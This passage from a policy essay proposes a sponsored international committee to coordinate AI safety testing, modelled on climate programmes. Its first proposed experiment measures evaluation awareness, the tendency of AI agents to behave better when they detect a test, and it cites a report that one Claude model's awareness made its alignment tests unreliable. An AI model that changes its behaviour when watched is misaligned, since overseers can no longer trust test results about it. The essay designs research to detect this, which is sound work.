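A workable body could start with three sponsors. The institutes' network would provide testing expertise and links to governments. The International Science Council, which already sponsors the WCRP, could bring in academic scientists from countries outside the network, including China. Singapore could host the staff, since it belongs to the network and already organises the conference on research priorities. Each sponsor would pay what it could, without the WCRP's rule that the lowest offer limits everyone else's.

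The sponsors would appoint a committee of 15 scientists for three years, with no more than five from AI companies. Members would use the procedure that Baig and colleagues tested, in which people score ideas alone, discuss them in pairs and then score them again. The committee would publish both sets of scores. It would choose one common experiment at a time, each with an end date.

The first experiment could examine whether AI agents behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. Casper and colleagues describe this ability, called evaluation awareness, as a growing problem. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found so much evaluation awareness in one Claude model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. Every developer that relies on safety tests has an interest in the answer, and the experiment would not require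 anyone to reveal how to build a weapon or a better model.

The experiment would work as follows:

1. The staff write 40 office tasks in which an agent could break a rule, for example by sending a customer's private details to the wrong person.
2. They prepare two versions of each task. One contains obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and the other looks as much like ordinary work as possible.
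3. Evaluators run each version 25 times on every model, with the same tools and instructions.
4. They compare how often the agent breaks the rule in the two versions.

This gives 1,000 runs of each version per model. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 2% of the obvious tests and 5% of the realistic ones. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about

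$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 runs, the difference is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. With 100 runs, the margin would be about 5 points, so the evaluators could not tell whether the agent had behaved differently. The true margin would be somewhat larger in both cases, because repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results.

The experiment could be falsely reassuring, because a model that recognises both versions as tests may behave well in both. Evaluators would therefore also have to ask people and other models to guess which tasks are tests. If they can easily identify the "realistic" version as a test, evaluators can conclude very little from a small difference between the versions.

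Developers could also train their models on published tasks, so the staff would publish each task only after replacing it. CMIP does not need this secrecy, since its centres must know exactly which simulation to run.

A rough budget for two rounds a year with 12 models might look like this:

| Item | Yearly cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Eight staff | 1,800,000 |
| Meetings and travel | 400,000 |
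| 48,000 test runs at $10 each | 480,000 |
| Reserve | 320,000 |
| Total | 3,000,000 |

The cost per run is a guess, and longer tasks could cost far more. Even if the runs cost ten times as much, the total would be about $7.3 million, a small fraction of the cost of a $19 billion collider. The body could not afford to train a large model, which is one reason not to call it a laboratory.

### Why companies might take part

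A company might join mainly because its competitors had. If buyers could see comparable results for eight developers, they would ask the ninth why it was missing. The body could test some of the ninth company's released models anyway, so the company would gain less by refusing.

Companies would also want fewer separate tests. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes that countries recognise each other's rules. Governments could apply the same idea to testing by accepting one result from the common test, so that developers did not have to repeat similar work for ten institutes. This would probably attract companies more than an appeal to the public good, but the institutes would first have to trust the body's results.

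Before publication, a company would get 30 days to point out mistakes. It could ask the staff to remove confidential details but could not block a score. The published results would state what kind of information was missing. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a reasonable model for the redactions.

Some companies may prefer a private arrangement. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop cited NASA's safety reporting system as a response to similar reluctance in aviation, where companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. A coordinating body could collect reports of failed safety tests in the same way and publish the common causes without naming the developers. It should keep those reports separate from the common experiment, whose purpose depends on naming developers.

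The committee should not begin until at least five developers have agreed to help, including one from the United States and one from China. CMIP uses a similar rule for its optional experiments. If too few developers agreed, the sponsors would learn this before hiring eight people.

### How the design compares with the climate cases

When the US military refused to let GATE use its bases, the planners moved the experiment from the Pacific to the Atlantic and still got good results. An AI committee could likewise study released models if it were denied access to internal ones, but it would lose more by switching. Tropical clouds in the Atlantic were similar enough to those in the Pacific, while the newest internal model may be dangerous because it can do things that no released model can.

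TOGA did well with a narrow goal, and the proposed experiment is narrower still. But El Niño forecasters found out within about a year whether they were right. Researchers can test whether an agent leaks private details, and companies could compare the results with what their agents do in ordinary use. There is no similar way to check whether a safety method will work on a much more capable future system. The committee's experiments would therefore be most reliable for everyday failures and much less reliable for the loss of control that worries many researchers most.

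CMIP's modelling centres follow its standards partly because they help write them, and AI companies should have the same opportunity. But CMIP keeps the centres' support by not ranking their models, and a useful safety test produces a ranking almost automatically. An AI company with a bad safety score could lose customers, whereas a climate centre with an unusually warm model may only be embarrassed, so the company has a much stronger reason to dispute the method or leave. The body would have to survive the first withdrawal by a major company and should plan for it.

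Unlike climate models, AI agents also sometimes appear to recognise an experiment and change what they do. The staff would have to keep redesigning the test to measure the same thing, so the test would need more permanent funding than CMIP's basic simulations.

The loss of the largest grant in the WCRP's 2026 budget shows the risk of relying heavily on one funder. The United States has many of the leading AI companies, but it voted against the UN panel, and President Trump has rejected calls for AI regulation. American support would be very valuable, but the body should be able to run its main test without it. One safeguard would be to cap each government's or company's contribution at a quarter of the budget. On a budget of $3 million, losing the largest donor would then cost at most $750,000, and the reserve would cover less than half of that.

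Better research would also not guarantee safer products. Casper and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. For child sexual abuse material, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and adoption the main obstacle. A coordinating body could make it easier to see which companies use the available safeguards, but customers or governments would have to make the others use them.
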